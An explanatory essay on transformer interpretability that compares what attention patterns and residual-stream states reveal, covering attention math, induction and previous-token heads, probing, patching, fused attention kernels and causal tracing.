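# What attention patterns add to residual-stream states in transformer interpretability

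## What residual-stream states and attention patterns record

Almost all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. These numbers include residual-stream states, which are running vectors that the network keeps for each piece of text and updates layer by layer. They also include attention patterns, tables of shares that record how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier position. Attention patterns are easy to draw, and researchers began drawing them soon after transformers appeared. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount the dispute that followed over whether attention could explain a model's internals at all.

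That dispute rests on the narrower question of what researchers can learn from attention patterns that they can't learn from residual-stream states alone. The answer depends on what else they have, especially whether they have the network's learned weights. This is because of how a single layer works.

### One layer, step by step

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table then maps each token to a fixed-length vector, which is the token's first residual-stream state. This vector has 2,880 coordinates in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

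Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and both blocks add their result to the state instead of replacing it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the rule for the Llama family of open models, whose design later families such as Qwen and Mistral largely follow:

x_new = x + F(norm(x))

Here x is the state and F is the block. Since blocks only add to the state, the state at any depth equals the embedding plus everything earlier blocks have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all the layers exchange information. A block's output stays in the stream until a later block writes something that cancels it.

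Residual-stream states don't record each attention head's output separately, because the outputs are added together. In gpt-oss-120b, for example, each attention block has 64 heads working in parallel, and comparing the state before and after the block gives a single vector that combines all 64 outputs.

The function norm rescales a state before a block uses it. The usual version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and applies a learned scale to each coordinate. Doubling a state therefore doesn't change what the next block computes from it, which depends only on the state's direction. The stream keeps the unscaled vector.

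The feed-forward block takes the state at one position, maps it into a wider space, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back. It uses the same weights at every position and takes no input from other positions, so in a standard transformer information moves between positions only through attention. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

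### Where a head reads and what it writes

Consider one attention head, and let position i be the reader. For every position j up to and including i, the head computes an attention score:

s_ij = x_i^T M x_j

The vectors x_i and x_j are the two states after normalization, and M is a matrix that the model learned in training and that stays fixed afterwards. Working code computes the same score in steps. It multiplies x_i by the query weights W_Q to get a short vector called the query, multiplies x_j by the key weights W_K to get a key, takes the dot product of the two, and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the query. M is W_Q^T W_K divided by that square root. Code doesn't compute M when running a model because M would have 2,880 × 2,880 entries (about 8.3 million) in gpt-oss-120b, while W_Q and W_K together have about 370,000. Writing the score in terms of M is still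 useful because it shows that the score depends on exactly two states and one fixed matrix.

M also has a much lower rank than its size would allow. Queries and keys in gpt-oss-120b have 64 coordinates each, so M has rank 64 at most, and a head's scores depend on no more than 64 of the 2,880 directions in which a state can vary. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of M's strength (the sum of its squared singular values) lies in fewer directions still. In the small model SmolLM2-135M, where the limit is 64, about 21 directions on average account for 90 per cent of M's strength. In Gemma 3 4B, the limit is 256 and the average is about 70. The weaker directions still seem to matter. When the researchers halved the rank of the key and value projections in two models, at most 15 per cent of the generated tokens matched the originals, though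 that change damaged the information the heads move as well as their choice of where to attend.

The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (sum over k ≤ i of exp(s_ik))

The attention pattern is the table of all the A_ij. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The remaining entries are never negative, and each row sums to one (*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, 2026). Much of the literature calls these entries "attention weights", which is misleading because, unlike the learned weights, they change with every input.

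Finally the head writes. Its output at position i is

o_i = sum over j ≤ i of A_ij W x_j

where W, the value-output map, is a second fixed matrix (the product W_O W_V in the usual notation). Elhage and colleagues drew from this form an observation on which much later work rests: where a head reads is separable from what it moves. M and the states fix the pattern, while W fixes what travels along it. They illustrate the split with a thought experiment on a model that has one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. Run the model once and record its patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen, and the output becomes a linear function of the tokens. All the nonlinearity of attention, normalization aside, sits in the pattern.

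However, an attention pattern does not record W. If W maps x_j close to zero, the head moves almost nothing from position j, even if its attention weight there is large.

The score formula has no term for word order. Most current open models add one through rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) works through the case of two coordinates. A query at position m rotates by mθ and a key at position n by nθ, so the rotations affect their dot product only through the difference, (n − m)θ. In matrix form, as in *CRoPE* (2026), a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two positions sits between W_Q^T and W_K, so M is a family of matrices, one for each distance. Identical states can therefore receive very different shares of attention because of their positions. If θ is a quarter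 turn, the query and key weights leave vectors unchanged, and every state is (1,0), then a state scores 1 with itself, 0 with its copy one position back and −1 with its copy two positions back. A real head rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, so the effect is less crude.

Some current models don't fit this description. The gpt-oss models add a learned bias to the denominator of the softmax, so the shares over tokens can sum to less than one and a head can read little from any of them. Linear attention differs more, because it compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size and keeps no separately retrievable entry for each past token. In the largest Qwen3.5 model, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), only 15 of 60 sequence-mixing layers use full softmax attention, and the other 45 have no softmax pattern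 to inspect. Other designs change the residual stream. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reviews some that keep several parallel streams for each token, or that replace the plain sum with a learned weighting of earlier outputs. Still, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compared 11 of the strongest open-weight models and found that they still use explicit retrieval from individual tokens, so the standard layer remains the right one to reason about first.

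### The same states under two heads

In a simplified example without normalization or positional information, three tokens have the states (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the third token supplies the query.

One head has M = diag(2,0), the matrix with 2 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it compares states on their first coordinate only. The third token's scores for the three positions are 2, 0 and 2. Exponentiating gives 7.39, 1 and 7.39, and dividing by their total of 15.78 gives shares of 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Another head has M = diag(0,2), so it compares states on their second coordinate only. The third token's scores become 0, 2 and 2, and its shares become 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. The full patterns are as follows.

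| Reading token | Shares under M = diag(2,0) | Shares under M = diag(0,2) |
|---|---|---|
| First, (1,0) | 1 | 1 |
| Second, (0,1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.12, 0.88 |
| Third, (1,1) | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | 0.06, 0.47, 0.47 |

A researcher who sees only the three states going into the layer cannot tell whether the third token attends mostly to the first token and itself, or mostly to the second token and itself.

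States alone do not determine the attention pattern, nor can they be uniquely recovered from it. With M = diag(2,0), the second coordinate of a state does not affect any score, so changing the second state from (0,1) to (0,7) leaves the whole pattern unchanged. The softmax discards more information, because adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the shares.

The head's output does leave a trace of its pattern in the next state. If W is the identity matrix, the head with M = diag(2,0) writes (0.94, 0.53) into the third token's state, and the head with M = diag(0,2) writes (0.53, 0.94). Telling these heads apart is harder for a researcher who doesn't know W, because a head with M = diag(0,2) and a W that swaps the two coordinates also writes (0.94, 0.53). In this small example, the first token's update would reveal which W the head uses. The first token can read only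 from itself, so its update is exactly W x_1, which is (1,0) under the identity and (0,1) under the swap. In a layer with 64 heads, the first token's update gives only the sum of 64 such terms.

### Four kinds of access

How much of this a researcher faces depends on which quantities they can access, so it helps to name the possible cases.

Read access means observing only the residual-stream states, at every position and depth. Write access also allows changing the states and letting the model continue from the altered values. Both are forms of residual-only access, since neither includes patterns or weights. Weight access means having the states together with the query and key weights, and therefore M. Pattern access means seeing the shares A_ij directly.

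Practical tools make much the same distinctions. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The plug-in has separate components for recording states, altering them while the model generates text, and recording queries and keys.

Being able to overwrite states reveals more than it may seem, because the model computes the effects of each change. In the two heads above, with W the identity in both, suppose the first token's state is overwritten with (0,0). Under M = diag(0,2), the third token's shares stay the same, and its update goes from (0.53, 0.94) to (0.47, 0.94), losing only the first token's small contribution. Under M = diag(2,0), the update goes from (0.94, 0.53) to (0.79, 0.89). The second coordinate rises even though the overwritten state had a zero there, so the shares must have shifted. The experimenter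 can therefore tell that the two heads read from different places without seeing M or A.

Qasim and colleagues ran SmolLM2-135M on a question about the language spoken in France and replaced its states at one layer with those from a question about the capital of Australia. The model answered "Canberra" no matter which of its 30 layers they chose. This result was certain in advance because the swap replaced all the input to the later layers, but the experiment does show how a researcher can use a model's weights without having a copy of them.

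Pattern access gives by far the largest record. For a text of 1,000 tokens, one full-attention layer of gpt-oss-120b takes in 2.88 million state coordinates and produces about 32 million attention shares. The number of shares grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of coordinates grows in proportion to the length.

For someone with the model's weights, an attention pattern adds no information to the residual-stream states. Each entry A_ij can be computed from the states, the query and key weights, the learned scale in the normalization, the rotation for each position, and the mask that blocks attention to later tokens (plus the softmax bias, in a model like gpt-oss). Qasim and colleagues tested the step that might have failed in practice, recomputing keys and values from the states, in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They compared the results element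 by element with the keys and values the model had stored, and the largest difference in every full-attention layer was exactly zero. Queries come from the same kind of projection and the softmax is a fixed function, so the patterns can be recomputed too.

This is nearly true by definition, since a model computes its keys this way. The test is still useful because it rules out numerical drift, including in models whose weights had been compressed to four bits. The one exception was in Gemma 3 4B, where attention in 29 of the 34 layers is limited to a sliding window of recent text. The recomputed keys did not match in those layers because the model counts positions from the start of the window. Reconstructing them therefore requires the local position as well as the state.

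Some serving software already relies on this equivalence. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that fast attention kernels do not store attention patterns. Ko and colleagues' plug-in saves queries and keys, then recomputes the attention patterns of chosen heads.

So for a researcher with weight access, seeing the patterns is a convenience. The open question concerns researchers with only read or write access, who lack M and, as the two-head example shows, cannot determine the patterns from the incoming states alone. Whether they could recover the patterns from a longer record of states, without the weights, is a separate problem.

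There are three views on how much that gap matters. One is that interpretability needs the patterns, because they show directly how tokens interact and because heads with known roles produce recognisable shapes in them, such as diagonals and vertical stripes (*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, 2026). Another is that the states are enough, because everything the model goes on to compute is a function of them and a researcher who can change them can observe the consequences directly. The third is that patterns are a poor guide to influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) supports this view, reporting that averaging attention across heads can be badly wrong about which earlier tokens shaped a model's answer, although a learned weighting of the heads predicts this well.

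## The view that attention patterns are needed: finding induction and previous-token heads

Researchers name many attention heads after their attention patterns, which show where each head reads. A previous-token head attends mainly to the position just before the current one, and an induction head attends to whichever token followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Researchers can check for this behavior directly if they can see the patterns. With only residual-stream states, they see the sum of every head's output in a layer and have to work out which head contributed what.

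That is the main argument that interpretability needs attention patterns. Induction and previous-token heads are a good test case because researchers know in detail how they work together.

### How the two heads work together

Suppose a text contains a token A followed by B, and later A appears again. A model with induction and previous-token heads becomes more likely to predict B next, whatever A and B are.

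The previous-token head acts first, in an earlier layer. At the position of B it attends one position back and writes a transformed copy of A into B's state. Ignoring normalization and all other blocks, that state becomes

x_B = e_B + P e_A

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two tokens and P is the previous-token head's value-output map. B's state now records which token came before it.

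When the model reaches the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes a score for every earlier position. The state at the second A contains e_A, so the score for B's position includes two terms:

e_A^T M e_B + e_A^T M P e_A

The first term compares A with B, and in a trained induction head it is small. The second compares A with the copy of A that the previous-token head wrote. If MP acts roughly like the identity on embeddings, this second term is about the squared length of e_A. At a position that follows some other token, it compares two different embeddings and is near zero. B's position therefore gets the highest score, and the softmax gives it most of the attention. The induction head's value-output map then copies B into the state at the second A, and the final matrix turns this copy into a higher probability for B.

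One layer isn't enough for this. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out that the states of B and the second A share no information before any attention takes place, so no choice of M could match them. They trained a model with two attention layers, one head in each and no feed-forward blocks, and worked out the whole circuit from its weights. The first layer's scores depended almost entirely on position and were highest for the preceding token. The second layer's scores were highest for positions where the first layer had retrieved a copy of the current token.

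In larger models, the link between the two heads can also be seen in the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared the directions each head writes to with the directions later heads use for their keys in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. In GPT-2 small, some of the largest overlaps were between the directions previous-token heads write to and those induction heads use for their keys. The researchers still needed scores based on attention patterns to identify the two types of head.

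### Scoring heads by their patterns

The usual test for induction heads comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which defines them by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the model's score for the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could attend to plausible next words without matching anything.

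To get the prefix-matching score, take N random tokens and repeat them once. For each token in the second copy, record the share of attention the head gives to the token after that token's first occurrence, then average:

prefix-matching score = (1/N) × sum over i from N+1 to 2N of A_(i, i−N+1)

The previous-token score is simpler. It is the average of A_(i, i−1) over every position after the first, on any text.

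With N = 3, the sequence might be "cup nine red cup nine red". The second "cup" is at position 4, and the token after the first "cup" is "nine" at position 2, so the first entry to record is A_42, followed by A_53 and A_64. The attention shares below are invented examples for an induction head, a previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly.

| Reading token | Token it should attend to | Induction head | Previous-token head | Even head |
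|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup (4) | nine (2) | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| nine (5) | red (3) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| red (6) | cup (4) | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Prefix-matching score | | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The head that attends evenly scores 0.21 because the sequence is so short. With 50 random tokens repeated once, it would score about 0.014. The formula has another problem. For a fixed N, the target always lies N − 1 positions back, so a head that attended to that distance regardless of content would get a perfect score. With N = 2, an ordinary previous-token head would too. Varying N removes this problem.

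An induction head is defined by prefix matching and copying, and the attention pattern shows only the first. Copying depends on the value-output map, which the pattern doesn't record, so Olsson and colleagues scored it separately. Some later work omits the copying score. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, select heads by prefix matching alone, on the grounds that nearly all heads copy to some extent and the copying score separates them poorly.

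### From two-layer models to Llama

Elhage and colleagues first described induction heads in 2021, in models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. A year later, Olsson and colleagues extended the search to 34 models and linked the heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later tokens. They measured this ability as the loss (the negative log of the probability the model gave the actual next token) at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In-context learning improved abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same period in which induction heads formed. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most of the induction heads were in the first half of the network.

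They also removed heads more than 50,000 times to measure the effect on the loss. This gave causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. The reported removal experiments also relied on attention patterns, because they deleted a head's output while holding the patterns of all later heads fixed. This isolates what the head passes on to later outputs, but it hides most of what a previous-token head does for induction, since that head works by changing where a later head attends.

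A replication published alongside the paper tested how much of a head's function its pattern captures. Olsson and colleagues report that Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research took two-layer models without feed-forward blocks and replaced the patterns of chosen heads with idealised ones. For the previous-token head, a pattern that attends exactly one position back recovered 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches of the current token recovered about 65 per cent, and adding matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 per cent. "Attends to the previous token" was therefore a nearly complete description of where the first head reads, but the textbook account of induction left a quarter to a third of the induction head's effect unexplained.

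Later researchers used the same scores on much larger models. Doan and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on sequences of 50 random tokens repeated four times, averaged the prefix-matching score over five draws, and ranked all 1,024 heads. They then gave the model ten examples and asked it to tell patterned strings such as "XHXH" from random ones. Disabling only the top-ranked head made little difference, but disabling three or more cut recall on patterned letter strings by about 75 per cent. Disabling several heads also made the model produce broken output, so part of the drop may reflect general damage. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing a small number of induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B reduced performance on similar tasks by up to about 32 per cent.

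### Where to draw the line

Selecting heads by score requires a threshold. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) divides each head's attention to the target position by a baseline for other positions. A head needs a ratio of at least 30 to get any label, 50 to count as part of the induction circuit and 100 to count as part of the previous-token circuit. The paper's formula sets the baseline as if attention were even, which would limit the ratio to 255 in the 256-token test sequences. Since Xu reports ratios as high as 98 million, the calculation presumably used each head's actual attention to other positions. If so, a head with a ratio of 50 puts only about 16 per cent of its attention on the right token.

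Each test sequence contains random filler, a pair A B, more filler and then A again, and the model has to predict B. Xu removed the heads that passed the threshold and, as a control, the same number of other heads from the same layers.

| Model | Induction heads found | Accuracy, intact | Induction heads removed | Previous-token heads removed | Control heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 of 128 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
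| OLMo 1B | 3 of 256 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 of 256 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The direction of the result is clear and confirms that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but the exact numbers are unreliable. The intact models get at most 5 per cent of the predictions right, so there is little accuracy to lose, and in OLMoE the control also removed most of that accuracy. When Xu repeated a control in Pythia 1B at a looser threshold, with different random choices of heads, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 per cent. Evidence from ordinary web text is more reassuring. At positions where the next token had appeared before, removing OLMoE's four induction heads did 7.5 times as much damage as removing the control heads.

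A head can pass the threshold for more than one role, so Xu screens every head for each role separately. In Pythia 410M, one head has a ratio of 124 for induction, and removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on the copying task. Its highest ratio, 287, is for the first token of the text, so a classifier that gives each head a single label would miss its induction role. Many heads get the first-token label because models often use that token as an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention whatever its content.

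Pattern scores also work on newer designs with little change. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 114-million-parameter model with latent attention, a DeepSeek design in which all the heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one compressed vector per token. They scored its 192 heads on 50 children's stories. Three heads, in layers 2, 3 and 10, had previous-token scores of about 0.95 or more. All five induction heads were in layer 12, with much lower scores of 0.19 to 0.25. S and colleagues suggest that the shared vector concentrates induction heads in one layer, but this is a guess based on a single model, with no ordinary transformer trained on the same data for comparison.

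### How much of attention is induction?

Researchers looking for induction heads usually give the model text with many repeats. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, instead recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model processed four novels. About 60 per cent of attention went to sinks. Of the rest, 8.1 per cent went to the previous token. The classic induction target, which is the token after the last occurrence of the current one, received 1.7 per cent of this non-sink attention. Another 1.7 per cent went to tokens that followed a similar internal state rather than an identical token.

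Few heads fit a single label. Oskin sorted attention into twelve operations, and the median head's top operation accounted for only 23 per cent of its attention outside the sinks. But some heads do specialise. One head in layer 18 put about half of its non-sink attention on tokens that followed an earlier match.

The census shows that a label based on a head's behavior on random tokens is a poor guide to what the head does most of the time. Induction may still be important to the model. Oskin removed no heads to test this, and a small share of attention at the right moment can decide a prediction. Novels also repeat exact phrases less often than code or lists of worked examples do.

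In the census, heads also attended more to tokens that followed longer matches. Tokens after a one-token match got 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance, rising to 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after three or more. This is consistent with the gain Scherlis got from adding two-token matches to the idealised pattern. It also means that the common tests measure slightly different things. In a fully repeated random sequence, the match grows with every token of the second copy, whereas Xu's sequences contain only one-token matches. That may be one reason why accuracy in Xu's test was so low to begin with.

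### Heads that the scores miss

A score built on matching tokens cannot detect a head that matches something more abstract. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for browsing the attention patterns of many heads over ordinary text, and use it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool's induction score, computed on real documents, works well for early layers, where induction heads often copy literally. In the middle layers, many heads perform what Luger and colleagues call fuzzy induction.

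One of these heads works on poetry, and in one poem it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so the attention doesn't count towards the induction score, but it is immediately visible in the pattern. To find out what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues split the attention score into contributions from features, which are directions in the residual stream that stand for recognisable properties. The largest contribution came from pairing a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the head makes the token it attends to more likely, in this case a line break, so only the matching differs. They also found heads that match words across languages, pair opposites, or connect the first item of one list with the first item of another.

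In this case the researchers used the attention pattern to find the right head and the right pair of tokens, but they needed the weights and the features to discover that the rule was about rhyme. Without the weights, they would have had to guess the rule from examples.

Earlier research had described another head, in an early layer, that helps the model track line width by attending from each line break to a previous one. Luger and colleagues browsed its patterns on a wide range of text and found two more behaviours. The head attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret". It also links the two parts of a year, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours, which is some evidence that they are distinct inside the model as well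 as to a human reader.

Even then, the description was incomplete. When the researchers fed the model every year in turn, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although the examples had suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999. Neither its patterns on real text nor the breakdown into features had revealed that limit. This head was also easy to interpret compared with most heads in middle layers, whose patterns are usually harder to read. These include two heads that Luger and colleagues traced to selecting answers and to picking out places that don't belong with the others.

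### What states can show without patterns

Researchers can look for induction without attention patterns, and the simplest method doesn't require residual-stream states either. They give the model a random sequence twice in one input and compare its loss on the two copies. Nothing in the first copy is predictable, so a much lower loss on the second means that the model is copying.

In simple settings, a sudden drop in loss during training is a very good sign that both kinds of head exist. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, built a task out of random vectors, in which the last vector resembles one earlier vector and the model must output the one that came after it. During training, the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly and flattened again. The previous-token and induction scores started near chance and rose to nearly 1 exactly when the loss dropped. This happened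 in every run that solved the task, across two model designs and a range of depths and context lengths. Muşat and colleagues saw the same coincidence in their simplified model. The inference is weaker on ordinary text, because a model can benefit from a longer context in many other ways.

Loss doesn't show which heads do the copying, and retraining the same model can change which ones do. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, on children's stories that sometimes included a secret code word for the model to recall later. All six runs learned to recall it. In one, four heads in the first layer did the copying, and late in training the model still got 94 per cent right after Xu removed all 32 heads in the last two layers. In another, partway through training, removing four heads from those two layers cut accuracy from 53 to 27 per cent.

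With read access to states, one can train a probe, a simple classifier that recovers some property from a state. To look for previous-token heads, the property to recover is the identity of the previous token, and the structure of a transformer makes the probe's success unusually strong evidence. Information about the token at position i − 1 can reach position i only from position i − 1, since earlier positions have no access to that token and feed-forward blocks don't move information between positions. In random text, neighbouring tokens give no clues about it either, so if a probe can recover the previous token from the state at position i, some head must have read from position i − 1. The first layer at which the probe succeeds is the layer where a head first did this.

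The probe doesn't show which of the layer's heads copied the previous token, or how strongly that head attended to it, since even a small share of attention may copy enough information for the probe to detect. It would also tend to miss later heads, because a head's output usually stays in the stream. Once one head has copied the previous token, a second head that copies it again may not make the probe more accurate. In the latent-attention model, a probe would probably succeed by layer 2 or 3 and then reveal little about the strong previous-token head in layer 10. S and colleagues trained probes on that model's states for properties such as the current token, its position and the next token, but not for the previous token.

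Induction heads are harder to find this way. Information about B can reach the second A from B itself or from any position in between that already contains it, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a head attended directly to B.

With write access, a researcher can use patching, which replaces a state in one run with its value from another. The researcher takes two texts that differ only in the token after the first A, which is B in one and D in the other, then runs the first text but at some depth replaces the state at B's position with D's state from the other run. If the model now predicts D after the second A, the induction head hadn't yet read that position, and if it still predicts B, the head already had. Repeating this at each depth shows which layer or layers do the reading.

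Here too, swapping whole states can identify a layer but cannot separate the heads within it. Two of the three induction heads that Xu found in Pythia 1B share a layer, as do all five in the latent-attention model.

Versions that need less compute can also point to the wrong layer. S and colleagues added noise to the first few tokens of a story and measured how much each layer's compressed vector changed, giving more weight to cases where the model's prediction got worse. Layer 15 scored highest, and layer 12, which holds all the induction heads, scored half as much. They did not restore the original values to see whether the prediction recovered, so this result is a correlation and a weaker test than patching. The stories may also have given the model little to copy. Still, a researcher using this ranking to find induction heads would have started at layer 15, three layers after the one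 that contains them.

Removing heads one at a time identifies individual heads without using their attention patterns. But it requires access to each head's separate output, which residual-only access doesn't provide, and it doesn't reveal what role a head plays. In Xu's three models, removing either the induction heads or the previous-token heads brought copying almost to zero. Telling the two types apart requires the attention patterns or the weights needed to compute them.

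## The view that residual-stream states are enough: tracing information by changing them

Researchers who work only with residual-stream states often can't tell which head in a layer did what. Many don't mind, because an attention pattern affects a model's output only through what the heads write into the states. If a pattern matters, changing the right state will show that it does, whichever head was involved.

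These researchers train probes on states, steer the model by adding a chosen vector to its states, or patch states from one run into another. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) calls the residual stream a natural target for patching because every layer reads from it and writes to it. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a viewer based on the same idea, which displays the states as a grid with one cell for each token and layer. The viewer translates any cell into the words it points towards, and the user can edit the cell and follow the effects. A user can watch facts about the subject of a sentence arrive at the last token without looking at any attention patterns.

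### What serving software exposes

Part of the appeal is practical, since the software that runs large models already makes states available. vLLM, the serving program that Ko and colleagues' plug-in extends, now has a built-in feature for extracting them. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the user chooses layers and gets a file with one vector per token for each layer ("hidden state" is another term for residual-stream state). The file can cover generated tokens as well as the prompt. It contains no attention data, and the feature doesn't let the user change the states.

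Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that developers built the extraction system mainly to train draft models, rather than for interpretability. Draft models are small models that guess a large model's next tokens so that the large model only has to check them. The data are bulky but manageable. For a text of about 8,000 tokens, the states from four layers of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B take up 268 MB.

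vLLM-Lens, a separate plug-in, adds write access. It records states and steers the model with added vectors while it generates text, and it currently works on the residual stream alone. It also handles models too large for one machine. On Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, it ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples in about four and a half minutes, using 16 GPUs.

ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* compares vLLM's feature for saving states with the project's own tool, DMI, which records much more. For Qwen3-4B, vLLM saves 37 arrays of states per request, while DMI makes about 438 recordings in each pass through the model, including queries, keys and values. Neither records attention patterns, because the GPU code that computes attention never stores them.

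### Why fused kernels leave no pattern to read

A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and a fused kernel combines several steps that would otherwise run separately. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the fused attention kernel that many current ones build on. Standard attention code computes the whole table of scores, writes it to the GPU's main memory, reads it back to apply the softmax, writes out the shares, and reads those back to compute the heads' outputs.

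*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that this table takes up 134 MB per head for a text of 8,192 tokens, or 4.3 GB for a layer with 32 heads. Qwen3-8B's states at one layer take up only 67 MB for a text of that length. Moving the table in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic, so FlashAttention avoids storing it. It loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into fast memory on the chip and does all the steps there.

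The softmax makes this difficult, because every share in a row depends on every score in that row. FlashAttention gets around this with running totals. Take the third token in the earlier example, whose scores under M = diag(2,0) were 2, 0 and 2, and suppose the kernel processes two positions at a time:

1. From the first block it keeps the largest score so far (2), the sum of the exponentials measured relative to it (1 + e^−2 = 1.14), and a sum of the two value vectors weighted by those exponentials.
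2. The second block adds 1 to the sum of exponentials, making 2.14, and adds its value vector to the weighted sum. If this block had contained a higher score, the kernel would first have scaled down both running sums to match.
3. Dividing the weighted sum by 2.14 gives the head's output.

The first token's share is 1/2.14, or 0.47, but the kernel never calculates that number because it discards the first block's scores before it has computed the total. The output is still exact, apart from rounding.

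In a test on GPT-2 medium, Dao and colleagues cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though their kernel did slightly more arithmetic. Later versions of the kernel keep the same design. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) notes that FlashAttention never writes the scores or the shares to the GPU's main memory.

A researcher with a copy of the model can switch to the slower standard attention code and read the attention patterns, or recompute them from queries and keys. Both methods take extra work and memory, while the residual-stream states pass through main memory anyway.

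### Tracing information by restoring states

The best-known demonstration of what states can reveal is an experiment on factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs:

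1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save the state at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one state, at one position and layer, with its value from the clean run. All later computation proceeds normally.

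Writing P for the probability of the correct answer, they define

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The indirect effect measures how much of the answer a single state can restore. Repeating the third run for every position and layer shows where the information is at each layer.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised that probability by 8.7 points, so one vector recovered almost half the loss. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a large effect, which was expected because the model produces its answer from them.

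Meng and colleagues then restored the output of one type of block at a time. Restoring feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention blocks there recovered 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts about the subject. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention blocks contribute more than feed-forward blocks at the same position.

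More recent work uses patching to explain how a model computes an answer as well as where. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is five days after Thursday?" and patched in states from other questions, using 4,096 pairs. When they patched in the last token's state at layer 15 from a question about two days after Monday, the model answered "Saturday", which is two days after Thursday. Across all the pairs, the model combined the new number of days with the original starting day in this way 81 per cent of the time. By layer 15, the last token's state therefore contains the number of days but not yet the starting day.

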